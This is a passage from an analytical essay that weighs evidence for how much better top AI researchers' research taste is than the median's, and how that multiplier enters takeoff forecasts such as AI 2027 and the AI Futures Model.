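|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 6.7 times |

Both rows assume that colleagues can use the dead researcher's chips as well as their own and that a lab of stars wouldn't duplicate its experiments. Substitution casts doubt on the second assumption. But the table shows that a small loss is not in itself evidence of a small multiplier, because a field with many researchers should lose little when a star dies, whatever the median-to-top ratio is.

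The star's advantage also depends on how replaceable ordinary researchers are. Suppose the star does 4 units of work for every unit the median researcher does, and others would have replaced five eighths of hers, as in the example of the 8 papers. Her counterfactual contribution is then 1.5 units. If nobody would have replaced any of the median researcher's work, she contributes only 1.5 times as much as he does. If others would have replaced five eighths of his work too, he contributes 0.375 units and the ratio is still 4. Azoulay and colleagues studied only the deaths of elite scientists, so they have no estimate for the median researcher. Ordinary work is probably easier to replace than outstanding work, which would make the ratio larger than 4.

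Counting papers also misses delays. If a discovery comes three years late because the scientist who would have made it has died, the number of papers in the field may not change at all, but the delay is what matters for takeoff models. Suppose a research programme needs ten discoveries, each dependent on the one before, and a star takes one year to make each discovery while an ordinary team takes three. If a star makes one discovery and ordinary teams make the other nine, the programme takes 28 years, and losing her lengthens it to 30. With stars making all ten, it would take 10 years. The taste multiplier is therefore 3, even though ordinary teams could eventually make every one of the stars' discoveries.

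A death also ends the flow of the star's ideas at the same time as it removes whatever was keeping other people out of the subfield. If losing her ideas lowers other people's output there by 5% and easier entry raises it by 10%, their output rises by about 5% overall. It would rise by the same amount if her ideas had been useless to others and easier entry had raised output by 5%. The co-authors' losses suggest that her ideas weren't useless, but they can't show how much the rest of the subfield got from them. An AI with a star's judgement needn't keep anyone away from a topic, so only the loss of ideas is relevant to its multiplier.

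Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in fields that depend on expensive equipment, where the rules for sharing it probably favour insiders, and they leave open whether the results hold in industrial research. AI research is industrial and depends on expensive equipment. A newcomer to a medical subfield can apply for her own grant, but at an AI lab she needs somebody to give her chips. If a lab's best researcher leaves and her share of the chips goes to her deputies, outsiders with new ideas may never get the chance to replace her.

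The death studies are therefore weak evidence against a figure like 3.7, since a loss of 5 to 8% per co-author is compatible with ratios far above or below it. The newcomers' highly cited papers are a better reason to doubt the figure, because they suggest that some of a star's record is due to her position. The losses to co-authors and PhD students suggest that the figure could be too low, because a ratio based on a researcher's own papers leaves out what she adds to other people's. How far these two effects cancel out in an AI lab depends on how often its researchers would have had the same ideas anyway, which no one has measured there.

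## What AI labs' anecdotes, pay and tests of judgement show

Physicists and medical researchers mostly publish their findings under their own names. AI labs publish much less, so the evidence from inside them consists largely of interviews with staff and data on pay. The staff interviewed often want to recruit, raise money or explain a success, and pay depends on much more than skill.

### Yolo runs and 10,000x researchers

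A cautious researcher with ten ideas for improving a model tests them one at a time and then combines the ones that worked. A researcher doing a "yolo run" (from "you only live once") puts all ten into a single training run, relying on her intuition that they will work. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) mentions skill at yolo runs as one of the talents that might set the very best researchers apart.

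Yolo runs can turn small differences in judgement into large differences in results. Suppose a run makes ten changes at once and succeeds only if all ten are good. The researcher learns nothing from a failed run, so she tries again with ten new changes.

| Chance that each change is good | Chance that all ten are good | Average runs per success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.9 |
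| 95% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

A researcher who is right about 80% of single changes saves almost no runs by using yolo runs instead of testing ten changes separately. A researcher who is right about 95% succeeds at yolo runs between five and six times as often, though she is right about single changes only 1.2 times as often. Colleagues who count successful runs will therefore describe a much bigger gap between the two than colleagues who count good ideas. In practice, researchers learn something from failed runs, so the gap is probably smaller than the table suggests.

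The largest number that people attach to such researchers, 10,000, appears in the title of a July 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, with Yi Tay, chief scientist of the start-up Reka. Reka had about 20 staff, compared with about 600 at OpenAI and 950 co-authors on Google's Gemini. A start-up of that size needs investors and recruits to believe that a few people can do the work of hundreds. Even if Reka's 20 people had fully matched OpenAI's 600, their output per person would have been 30 times as high, and some of that would have come from reading what larger labs had already worked out.

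Alan Eustace claimed, when he was a vice president of engineering at Google, that a top engineer is worth 300 times the average. He said he would rather lose a whole incoming class of engineering graduates than one exceptional technologist, and many Google services, such as Gmail, started with a single person. He was also trying to hire such people. A blog post in Communications of the ACM points out that he was talking about how valuable people are, not how much useful code they write. An engineer who has one idea that reaches hundreds of millions of users may be worth 300 times the average to Google without being 300 times better at having ideas.

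*Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence. He gave no ratio, and he was competing for those people himself. His claim could be true even if they were only slightly better than everyone else, because labs only have enough chips for a few people to try their most ambitious ideas.

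In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei recalls trying to imitate successful people and realising that he would never surpass them at their own strengths. One of his examples is a researcher who does yolo runs more successfully. Wei is easier to believe than someone who is recruiting, because he had less to gain and was admitting that others are better. But his remark is only evidence that researchers differ, not of how much they differ.

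Other insiders think taste isn't scarce. In a podcast interview from WhynotTV (2026), the guest Jiayi says that ideas are easy to come by and that what matters is how many a team can verify in a given time, which depends on its engineering. Jiayi also thinks that people who work in a field for long enough develop a sense of which research is good. In takeoff models, this would mean that throughput matters more than taste and that the median-to-top ratio for taste among experienced staff is small. Good engineers have an incentive to believe this, just as researchers known for their intuition have an incentive to believe the opposite.

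### Credit after a success

Interviewers talk to people whose projects worked. Suppose a tenth of the researchers at a lab judge 90% of changes correctly and the rest judge 80% correctly. According to the table above, a yolo run works 35% of the time for the better group and 11% of the time for the others. If someone's first yolo run succeeds, there is only a 27% chance that she belongs to the better group, because the other group is nine times as large. If her second one succeeds too, the chance is 54%. So a researcher with two famous successes in a row could easily be an ordinary one who got lucky.

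In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers discuss the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them, Noam Brown, says the work was "mostly Alex", meaning Alex Wei, who had been developing the technique for a while before the other two helped. Brown isn't boasting, since he gives himself little credit. But he also says that OpenAI gives its researchers a lot of freedom, which would appeal to potential recruits.

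The three of them also started from models that many colleagues had built. Alex Wei may well have contributed most of what was new in OpenAI's attempt, but his counterfactual contribution to the field was smaller, since Google DeepMind announced the same gold-medal score on the same problems within days.

Hindsight also makes people sound more certain than they were. In an earlier Sequoia Capital interview about o1, OpenAI's first big model trained to reason at length before answering, the host asked the researchers whether they had always been convinced it would work. Brown replied that they had been convinced something in this direction was promising, but that the path had never been clear. Other researchers, at OpenAI or other labs, were presumably just as convinced about directions that failed. A fair estimate of taste would need to include both groups and a record of what each person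 predicted before the results came in.

### The 10x programmer

Software companies have argued about exceptional programmers for more than half a century, and the best-known figure in that argument has grown since it was first published. It comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, a 1968 article by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, which examined whether people debug faster at a terminal connected directly to the computer than when they hand in their program and wait two hours for the result.

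Twelve professional programmers, with seven years' experience on average, each wrote one program to evaluate algebraic equations and another to find the way through a maze. They each debugged one program at a terminal and the other by the slower method, until both passed a standard set of tests. The differences between people were much larger than the difference between the two methods. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28. For the maze program, the ratio was 26.

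These numbers compare the best programmer with the worst. Sackman and colleagues described a long tail of poor performers who took 5, 10 or 20 times as long as good ones, and recommended finding ways to weed them out. They did not find programmers who were many times better than a typical one.

The first criticism came from Lampson (1967), who replied to an earlier paper on the same experiment, in the same journal issue, that Grant and Sackman had failed to consider what their numbers meant. The 28:1 ratio spread anyway. The Computer Boys, a historian's website, describes Laurent Bossavit's account of how data from this single, very limited study gradually became an established fact. People also changed what the ratio meant. Nexus Decode's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), a blog post sceptical of the whole idea, says estimates for top performers against average ones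 range from 10:1 to 28:1, although the 28:1 ratio compared the top with the bottom.

Lutz Prechelt went back to the original data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999). The 28:1 ratio came from a group that mixed people who had debugged at a terminal with people who had used the slower method. The group also included three people who had written in assembly language, which takes much more work than the language the others used, and two of them were the slowest of all. Prechelt also argued that comparing the extremes makes little sense, because in a large enough group somebody will always take still longer. He preferred to compare a typical slow person with a typical fast one.

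| Comparison of debugging times | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Slowest with fastest, all twelve people | 28 |
| Slowest with fastest, same working method | 14 |
| Slowest with fastest, same method, no assembly language | 9.5 |
| Median of the slowest quarter with median of the fastest quarter | 5.8 |
| Median of the slower half with median of the faster half | 3.3 |

(Prechelt's text attributes the 28 to the maze, but the 1968 article lists it under the algebra program. The last two ratios include the assembly programmers.)

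He then collected data on 614 people doing 61 programming tasks, most of them computer science students. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter, and the slower half took about twice as long as the faster half. A 1984 field study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations found a ratio of 1.9 between the halves. If programming speed is lognormal, ratios like these imply that the programmer at the 99.9th percentile is 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the median.

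Even after these corrections, a ratio can mislead if it compares the wrong end of the distribution with the median. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses a later Prechelt dataset to conclude that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, because the 90th percentile is 3.7 times the median. But the other percentiles in that comparison are of hours worked. If this one is too, the 3.7 means that a slow programmer takes 3.7 times as long as a typical one, not that a good one is 3.7 times as fast. It would then not be comparable to the AI Futures Model's 3.7, which describes the fast end of the distribution.

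One person's speed also varies from task to task. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Magne Jørgensen analysed four datasets in which developers had solved the same programming tasks, 21 in all. The more productive half were 2.44 times as productive as the other half, but about 30% of the variance was within individual developers. If productivity is lognormal, the raw spread implies a ratio of about 5 at the 99.9th percentile, and removing that 30% lowers it to about 4. Jørgensen found that a lognormal, or a power law with a cut-off tail, fitted the data best. He also found no sign that productive developers pull further ahead as they gain experience.

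According to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2020), its researcher Bill Nichols found evidence against the idea that some programmers are inherently far more productive than others.

Studies inside companies find much larger gaps. In one that Jørgensen describes, almost 200 programmers worked on the same application over 12 years. The top quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and the best programmer completed 8.3%, about 17 times the average. But not everyone worked on the application full time, so this ratio, like paper counts, reflects how much people worked as well as how skilled they were.

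The programming studies measure how fast people complete tasks set by others, so they are evidence about execution, not taste. But they show how easily a comparison of the best with the worst gets reported as one of the best with the typical. If taste varies as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of a thousand researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median one and about 14 times that of the worst. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey required lab employees to compare the best with the median, and anyone who compared the best with a weak colleague instead would have given too high an answer.

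### What pay measures

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their belief in a large spread partly on pay. They also infer from salaries that the median researcher is much closer to the worst than to the best, as one would expect from selective hiring.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar at a leading lab. Superstars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn about a million dollars. If pay were proportional to skill, the median-to-top skill ratio inside a lab would be above 10, and a superstar would be about 600 times as skilled as a postdoc.

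Epoch AI uses the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea of the superstar effect to argue that pay isn't proportional to skill. Under this effect, small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. One of the two conditions for this is that one person's work can reach a very large market. An actor's film can play to any number of people at once, but a truck driver can drive only one truck. In American data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

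The second condition is that more labour can't make up for lower quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and no number of slower runners could have replaced him. Employers wouldn't pay so much for one person if they could get the same result from several cheaper people.

Epoch AI thinks both conditions hold for AI researchers. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a single improvement can reach all of them. Labs also have only enough chips for a limited number of experiments, so hiring more people doesn't let them try many more ideas. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher gets them from two. These hit rates are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a researcher 1.5 times as good can be worth far more than 1.5 times the pay.

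Suppose each useful insight adds $20 million to the lab's yearly profit, and labs can easily hire very good researchers for $1 million a year. The superstar's third insight is worth $20 million, so competing labs would bid her pay up to about $21 million, 21 times the very good researcher's pay. If an insight adds $100 million, they would bid up to $101 million. Her pay rises nearly fivefold because the same insight is worth more, even though she is no better at research.

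Whether this works depends on what the superstar is better at. If she is better at noticing things in results, a lab could have two very good researchers study the same ten experiments. If each independently has a 20% chance of learning something from any one experiment, together they will get an insight from 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of them. That is 3.6 insights on average from two lower-paid people, compared with the superstar's three. Epoch AI avoids this result by assuming that very good researchers would all find the same two insights. If the superstar is better at choosing which ten experiments to run, a second very good researcher doesn't help, because the two would share the ten slots and still get two insights. Enormous pay gaps therefore suggest that companies think top researchers have something that more staff can't supply, and skill at choosing experiments fits this better than skill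 at interpreting them.

Companies may also pay for things other than skill. Epoch AI mentions that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer hasn't run. Many top researchers also manage teams, so their pay partly reflects other people's work. Labs that see themselves in a race may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. They may also overestimate how much researchers differ. However, a company may hold down its best people's pay to avoid upsetting everyone else, which would make the gap in pay smaller than the gap in value.

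Epoch AI points out that if a 100-fold pay gap came from a 100-fold difference in quality, simulating a top researcher might speed up research much more than simulating an average one, but the superstar effect means that the difference in quality could be much smaller. This is a good objection to reading a multiplier off salaries. It is a weaker objection to the takeoff models' figures of 3.25 and 3.7, which are already far below the pay ratios. Pay is compatible with those figures, but also with 1.5 or 10. The asymmetry that Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed is weak evidence too, because the superstar effect would stretch the top of the pay scale more than the bottom even if ability were symmetrical.

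### Meta's recruits and the NanoGPT speedrun

In 2025, Meta tried to recruit top people from OpenAI, allegedly with packages of $100 million, and it has since released a new series of models called Muse. Comparing Meta's progress before and after the recruits arrived might show how much star researchers are worth.

The effect of hiring stars could be hard to see even if they were as good as the takeoff models assume. In the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. If a company with 1,000 researchers and that spread of taste hires 50 people at the 99.9th percentile, and everyone gets an equal share of the chips, its progress per experiment rises by 11%. With a ratio of 8.5, it rises by 27%. A company that expands its computing power by half in the same year will have trouble separating either gain from the effect of that expansion.

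How the company divides its chips matters much more. If it gives half of them to the 50 stars, its progress per experiment rises 2.2-fold with a ratio of 3.7 and 3.8-fold with a ratio of 8.5. Outsiders don't know how the chips are divided, so they can't infer the recruits' taste from the company's models.

The recruits would also bring what they had learned at their previous employers. If OpenAI has already tested ten approaches and a new arrival knows which one works, her first project at Meta will look like good judgement. This advantage fades as her knowledge goes out of date, so her first year is a poor guide to her taste. Later results would be hard to interpret too, because Meta's managers, data and chips will have changed. A disappointing model wouldn't prove that the recruits were ordinary researchers either, since they might have had too little time or spent it learning to work together.

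Public contests avoid some of these problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the least time. Everyone runs the final test on the same set of chips, so a contributor can't set a record just by having a bigger computer. A public log lists who contributed each improvement and how much time it saved.

Even so, a list of records gives only a rough measure of taste. Suppose one person cuts the record time from ten minutes to five, and a year later another cuts it from five to four. The first contributed five times as much in minutes saved, or about three times as much in logarithms, which are fairer because each record multiplies the speed. But the first person had an easier job because the obvious improvements were still available, and the second might have found them too if she had started earlier.

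The log also leaves out failures. A contributor with five records might have tried ten ideas or a thousand, and only the first would suggest unusual taste. People choose how much of their spare time to spend on the contest, so the number of records measures output per year, which has the same problems as counting papers. Each run takes minutes, so someone with mediocre judgement can test hundreds of changes in a few days, whereas a researcher at a leading lab may get one large run a month. Good judgement should therefore give less of an advantage in a speedrun than at a lab, though the contest doesn't measure how much less.

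### Asking experts to judge the same proposals

Having everyone judge the same research ideas removes the confounds of chips, time and reputation. For the *TASTE* benchmark, Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

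When the researchers worked alone, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. It reached 68% only for judgements that the researcher was strongly confident in after discussion. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one such confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of the 85 pairs where they had a preference.

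The 77% is how often experts agreed with another expert's most confident judgements, after Baig and colleagues removed the difficult cases. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better, so the figure doesn't show how often experts are right. It also depends on which pairs were kept, because Baig and colleagues limited how often any one proposal could appear. When they chose randomly which pairs to drop, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

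Agreement does allow a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, two researchers each spot it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies 62%. The true accuracy is lower if the researchers share mistaken beliefs, because they would then agree on the wrong proposal more often.

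Accuracy at choosing between two proposals doesn't directly give a taste multiplier. Suppose the better proposal in each pair is worth 10 units of progress and the worse one 1. A researcher who is right 87% of the time gets 8.8 units on average, and one who is right 62% of the time gets 6.6, so the first is only 1.3 times as productive. With only two options, even a perfect judge gets less than twice as much progress as a coin flip. Accuracy matters more when there are more options, and researchers at a lab choose from far more than two.

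The test doesn't measure the spread between individuals either. The 77% describes the experts as a group, and one of the ten supplied 38 of the 92 answers that the benchmark counts as correct. Distinguishing someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is right 70% of the time would also require each of them to judge about 290 pairs, more than three times as many as the benchmark contains.

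Some of the disagreement wasn't about skill. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work in new situations. In those cases, the better forecaster has better taste. In 21% of all cases they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A median-to-top ratio assumes everyone's taste lies on a single scale, which fits differences in forecasting better than differences in what people value.

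The proposals were also mostly ordinary. A score of 5 meant a proposal was as good as one from an experienced full-time researcher, and only 14% of scores were 4 or 5. If the best researchers stand out mainly by recognising the rare excellent idea, they would look much like everyone else on a test with few excellent ideas.

Sherburn's *TasteVal* comes closer to what the takeoff models need, because it scores people by the progress their experiments make rather than by whether others agree with them. But its human baseline keeps only the best attempt at each task, so it doesn't show how much the experts differed. Measuring the spread would require many researchers to attempt the same problems with the same chips, and each researcher to attempt several of them so that luck averages out.

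## From differences between people to a multiplier for a whole lab

Tests like *TasteVal* score one researcher at a time, but takeoff models need an estimate of how fast a whole lab would move. Even if everyone agreed that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, replacing the whole staff with researchers that good could make the lab 3.4 times faster, 1.9 times faster, or hardly faster at all, depending on how their judgements combine.

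### Three ways to combine taste

The AI Futures Model takes the mean of everyone's taste. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With the model's s of 0.42, the mean is 1.09 times the median. A lab with this spread makes as much progress per experiment as one where everybody has a taste of 1.09. If everyone had the top taste of 3.7, progress per experiment would be 3.7 / 1.09, or 3.4, times higher. The mean is close to the median because outstanding people are rare. In a lab of a thousand, the best three account for only about 1% of the total taste.

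In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead took the square root of the gain from replacing an all-median staff with an all-best one. For a best-to-median ratio of 3.7, the square root is 1.9. This implies that the actual lab already performs as if everyone had 1.9 times the median taste, much better than its staff's average. Under the mean rule, replacing the actual staff with an all-best one would capture 93% of that gain on a log scale, rather than half.

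A third possibility is that a few leaders choose everyone's experiments. If the best researcher already picks every experiment, giving her taste to the rest of the staff adds nothing.

| Rule | Taste of the actual lab | Speedup from an all-top staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone's taste | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| Halfway, in logarithms | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The best researcher decides everything | 3.7 | 1.0 |

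The choice of rule would have changed AI 2027's forecast a great deal. If the best researcher is one in a thousand and skill is lognormal, the mean rule converts the survey's 6.25 for all research skills to 5.2 instead of 2.5. This raises the progress multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from 25 to about 52. If leaders already decide everything, the progress multiplier falls to 10.

The rule also affects when the gains begin. In the AI Futures Model, AIs replace whichever researchers have worse taste than they do. An AI with median taste replaces the bottom half of the staff and raises the lab's taste by only 12%. One at the 90th percentile makes the lab 1.6 times faster, and one that matches the best human makes it 3.4 times faster. If the best researcher already chose everything, an AI's taste would not speed up the lab until it surpassed hers.

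Once every researcher is the same AI, their mean taste equals the best taste, so an AI with ten times the taste makes the lab ten times faster under any of the rules. The tenfold step from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) therefore doesn't depend on how human judgements combine.

### Who sets the direction

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler timelines model, questioned the mean rule after discussing the AI Futures Model with the people who made it. He thought the top 0.3% of researchers probably add more to a lab's taste than 0.3% × 3.7, because they can set research directions. Lifland replied that the forecasters had meant to replace the mean but ran out of time. He said a more faithful method would be pretty complicated, because the model would have to track how much compute each human and AI has for experiments.

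A crude version is easy to work out by hand. It weights each person's taste by the share of the lab's experiments they choose, rather than counting everyone equally. The table shows the result for a lab of a thousand people in which the three best researchers choose more than an equal share of the experiments and everyone else splits the rest.

| Share of experiments that the best three choose | Taste of the actual lab | Speedup from an all-top staff |
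|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (an equal share) | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 33% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

So AI 2027's rule is right if three people in a thousand choose about a third of the experiments. This isn't absurd, because in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month, one big training run uses most of the compute, and presumably a few senior people decide what goes into it.

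One leader can set a direction for hundreds of researchers, but each of them still has to interpret her own results. Suppose choosing directions accounts for half of a lab's taste on the log scale, and all other choices account for the other half. If the best researcher sets the directions and the staff make the other choices with average taste, the lab's taste is √3.7 × √1.09, or 2.0. A staff who all matched the best researcher would then make the lab 1.8 times faster, close to the figure in AI 2027.

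The studies of star scientists partly support Kwa. When a star died, her co-authors lost 5 to 8% of their output, whereas under the mean rule nobody's judgement affects anyone else's work. But that doesn't show that a lab already gets everything its best researcher has to offer. If she works 2,000 hours a year and oversees a thousand people, she has two hours a year for each of them. Most of their experiments get very little of her attention, and a SAR running in many copies could give each one as much as it needed. Even a lab where she sets every direction would therefore gain something, so the 1.0 in the tables is too low.

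### When good researchers want the same experiment

All of these rules assume that one person's good choices don't use up the good choices available to others. Suppose a lab can choose from 100 experiments, of which ten are worth 10 units of progress each and the rest are worth 1. Someone who picks at random averages 1.9 units per experiment. One perfect judge who runs five experiments gets 10 units from each, 5.3 times the random average. But if ten perfect judges run five each, they use up the ten good experiments and get 1 unit from each of the other forty. The lab makes 140 units of progress, only 1.5 times the 95 it would average by choosing at random.

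The AI Futures Model has diminishing returns to coding labour, but its averaging rule has no penalty for researchers who have the same idea. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put this kind of overlap at the centre. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. Humans can reach all of the apples and AI agents can reach only the lower ones, a share λ of the total. If H and A are the amounts of human and agent effort, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples that are still there, then

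apples remaining = λ × e^(−(h × H + a × A)) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h × H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both humans and agents pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only humans can reach. Each unit of effort yields a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach, so it yields fewer than the unit before it.

Suppose one human finds 20% of the remaining ideas in a year, while one agent can reach 40% of all the ideas and finds half of the remaining ones within its reach in a year. In the first year, either of them alone finds 20% of all the ideas, so they look equally good.

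| Team | Share of ideas found in a year |
|---|---|
| One human, or one agent | 20% |
| Two humans | 36% |
| One human and one agent | 36% |
| Two agents | 30% |
| Ten humans | 89% |
| Ten agents | 40% |

The second agent adds only 10 percentage points because it searches where the first has already looked, while a second human adds 16. No number of agents could find more than 40%, which is what 2.3 humans would find. Adding a human to an agent is better than adding another agent. Lifland acknowledged that the AI Futures Model doesn't really capture this way that human and AI taste complement each other.

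Diminishing returns apply to people too, but they don't necessarily reduce the lab's multiplier. Suppose ten researchers with 3.7 times the median taste find ideas 3.7 times as fast as the ten humans in the table. After a year they have found over 99.9% of the ideas, only about 1.1 times as many as the median team's 89%. But they reached 89% in about 14 weeks. Takeoff models are about speed, and these researchers are still 3.7 times as fast, because the median team also had fewer ideas left to find as it went.

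The effect of overlap on the multiplier depends on what good taste is. If it means picking the best experiments from a list that everyone can see, a lab full of excellent researchers exhausts the list and the multiplier shrinks. If it means finding every idea faster, the multiplier stays the same. If it means finding ideas that others would never find, the multiplier grows as the others run out of ideas, since ten agents can't match ten humans however long they search. The best physicists in the study by Sinatra and colleagues had results as unpredictable as everyone else's, which is evidence against the first possibility, but nobody has distinguished between the other two.

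Cunningham and Shetty's evidence that reach matters comes mostly from AI agents. In the NanoGPT speedrun, human contributors introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, and cut the training time by 21%. AI systems' contributions included replacing slow loops with faster library calls and merging two chip operations, each worth about 1%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his training code over two days. About 20 helped, and together they improved training time by about 11%. Karpathy called them real improvements that he had missed, but not groundbreaking research.

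These examples are from early 2026 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. Cunningham and Shetty estimate an agent's contribution at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. The examples also compare agents with humans, so they don't show that the best human researchers reach ideas that median ones never would.

The model assumes that researchers search independently and that each unit of effort finds new ideas in proportion to how many remain. Epoch AI calls both assumptions debatable. Real researchers talk to each other, divide up the work and have different backgrounds, which should reduce overlap. Cunningham and Shetty concede that people can direct their attention, but they aren't sure whether this would significantly change their conclusions.

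If the model is right, better AI researchers may not give a lab a lasting multiplier. Each new generation of agents would quickly make the discoveries newly within its reach, and progress would then return to the rate humans could sustain. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because new AI models come out often and each human discovery gives agents more to work on. A lab staffed by SARs would have no humans to go beyond the agents' limit, so it would depend on the next generation of AI to do so.

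### Quality counted as quantity

Five months later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. They listed the apple-picking model among the best evidence against such an acceleration, but left it out of their own calculation. That calculation combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort.

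Cunningham and colleagues treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and cite estimates that an extra point is worth having 16 to 35% more AI researchers. The apple-picking model has no such exchange rate, because no number of weaker agents can replace one with a longer reach. Cunningham and colleagues leave modelling research taste to future work, so their results neither confirm nor refute the apple-picking model.

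They do provide a threshold against which to compare a taste multiplier. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research effort × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the first factor at 1 and the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, and its models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, which implies a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect per point is probably rising.

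That 9% comes mainly from help with engineering. Suppose AI taste now adds nothing, reaches the level of the best human over the next 16 points, and multiplies research effort as it does in the AI Futures Model. Under the mean rule, the 3.4-fold gain adds about 8% per point. Under AI 2027's rule, the 1.9-fold gain adds about 4%. If help with engineering keeps adding 9%, the total is slightly above the 15% threshold under the mean rule and slightly below it under AI 2027's. This estimate is rough and has one very doubtful input, but even if everybody accepts the 3.7, the rule for combining taste could determine whether the acceleration sustains itself.

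### A staff of copies

AI 2027 applies a discount for lost diversity because a lab staffed by SARs has mostly copies of one AI, and a copy can't ask a colleague with a fresh perspective to catch what it missed. A human lab in which everyone is as good as the best researcher still has a thousand different people.

For this discount, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply progress by 0.8 to 1 for a superhuman coder, noting that the copies can still ask humans for help. For a SAR they use 0.3 to 1 in one estimate and 0.25 to 0.95 in the one they relied on. They cite no data for these guesses. A larger discount for researchers than for coders makes sense, because a test can expose a bug in minutes while a bad research direction may look fine for months.

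The definition of a SAR may remove part of the problem, because it requires expertise broad enough to do the jobs of other top researchers with complementary skills, not only the job of the single best one. So the discount should cover only the mistakes that all of the copies make in every field, not missing expertise.

The apple-picking approach suggests that a fixed discount is the wrong form. Suppose every top researcher misses 30% of the good ideas. In a lab of different people, at least one person can see almost any given good idea, but a lab of copies never finds the 30% they all miss. Both labs start at the same pace because each researcher can see 70% of the ideas. The copies then fall behind as they use up their smaller pool of ideas.

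| Share of the ideas they can see that the copies have found | Pace of the copies, relative to a diverse lab after the same effort |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 16% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.25 |

A lab with one set of blind spots thus passes through Kokotajlo and Lifland's whole range as it uses up its ideas. The discount stays close to 1 if discoveries keep opening up new ideas, or if the next generation of AI arrives with different blind spots before the old ideas run out. A company could also train several different models, although that takes compute.

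The next table multiplies the discount by the gain from an all-top staff under each rule, leaving out the AIs' speed and numbers.

| Rule for combining taste | Discount of 0.25 | Discount of 0.5 | Discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone's taste | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Halfway, in logarithms | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| The best researcher decides everything | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

With AI 2027's rule and a discount of 0.5, copies of the best researcher would choose and interpret experiments no better as a group than the original mixed staff, so all of the speedup would have to come from working faster and in larger numbers. A discount of 0.25 would also roughly halve the later milestones' multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000.

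## Extending the human spread beyond the best human

Copies of a lab's best researcher would choose experiments about as well as she does, no matter how many the lab runs. The larger multipliers in AI 2027, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for superintelligence, require AIs with better research taste than anyone alive. Nobody can survey such researchers, so the forecasters inferred how good they could be from how much human researchers differ.

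### The case for headroom

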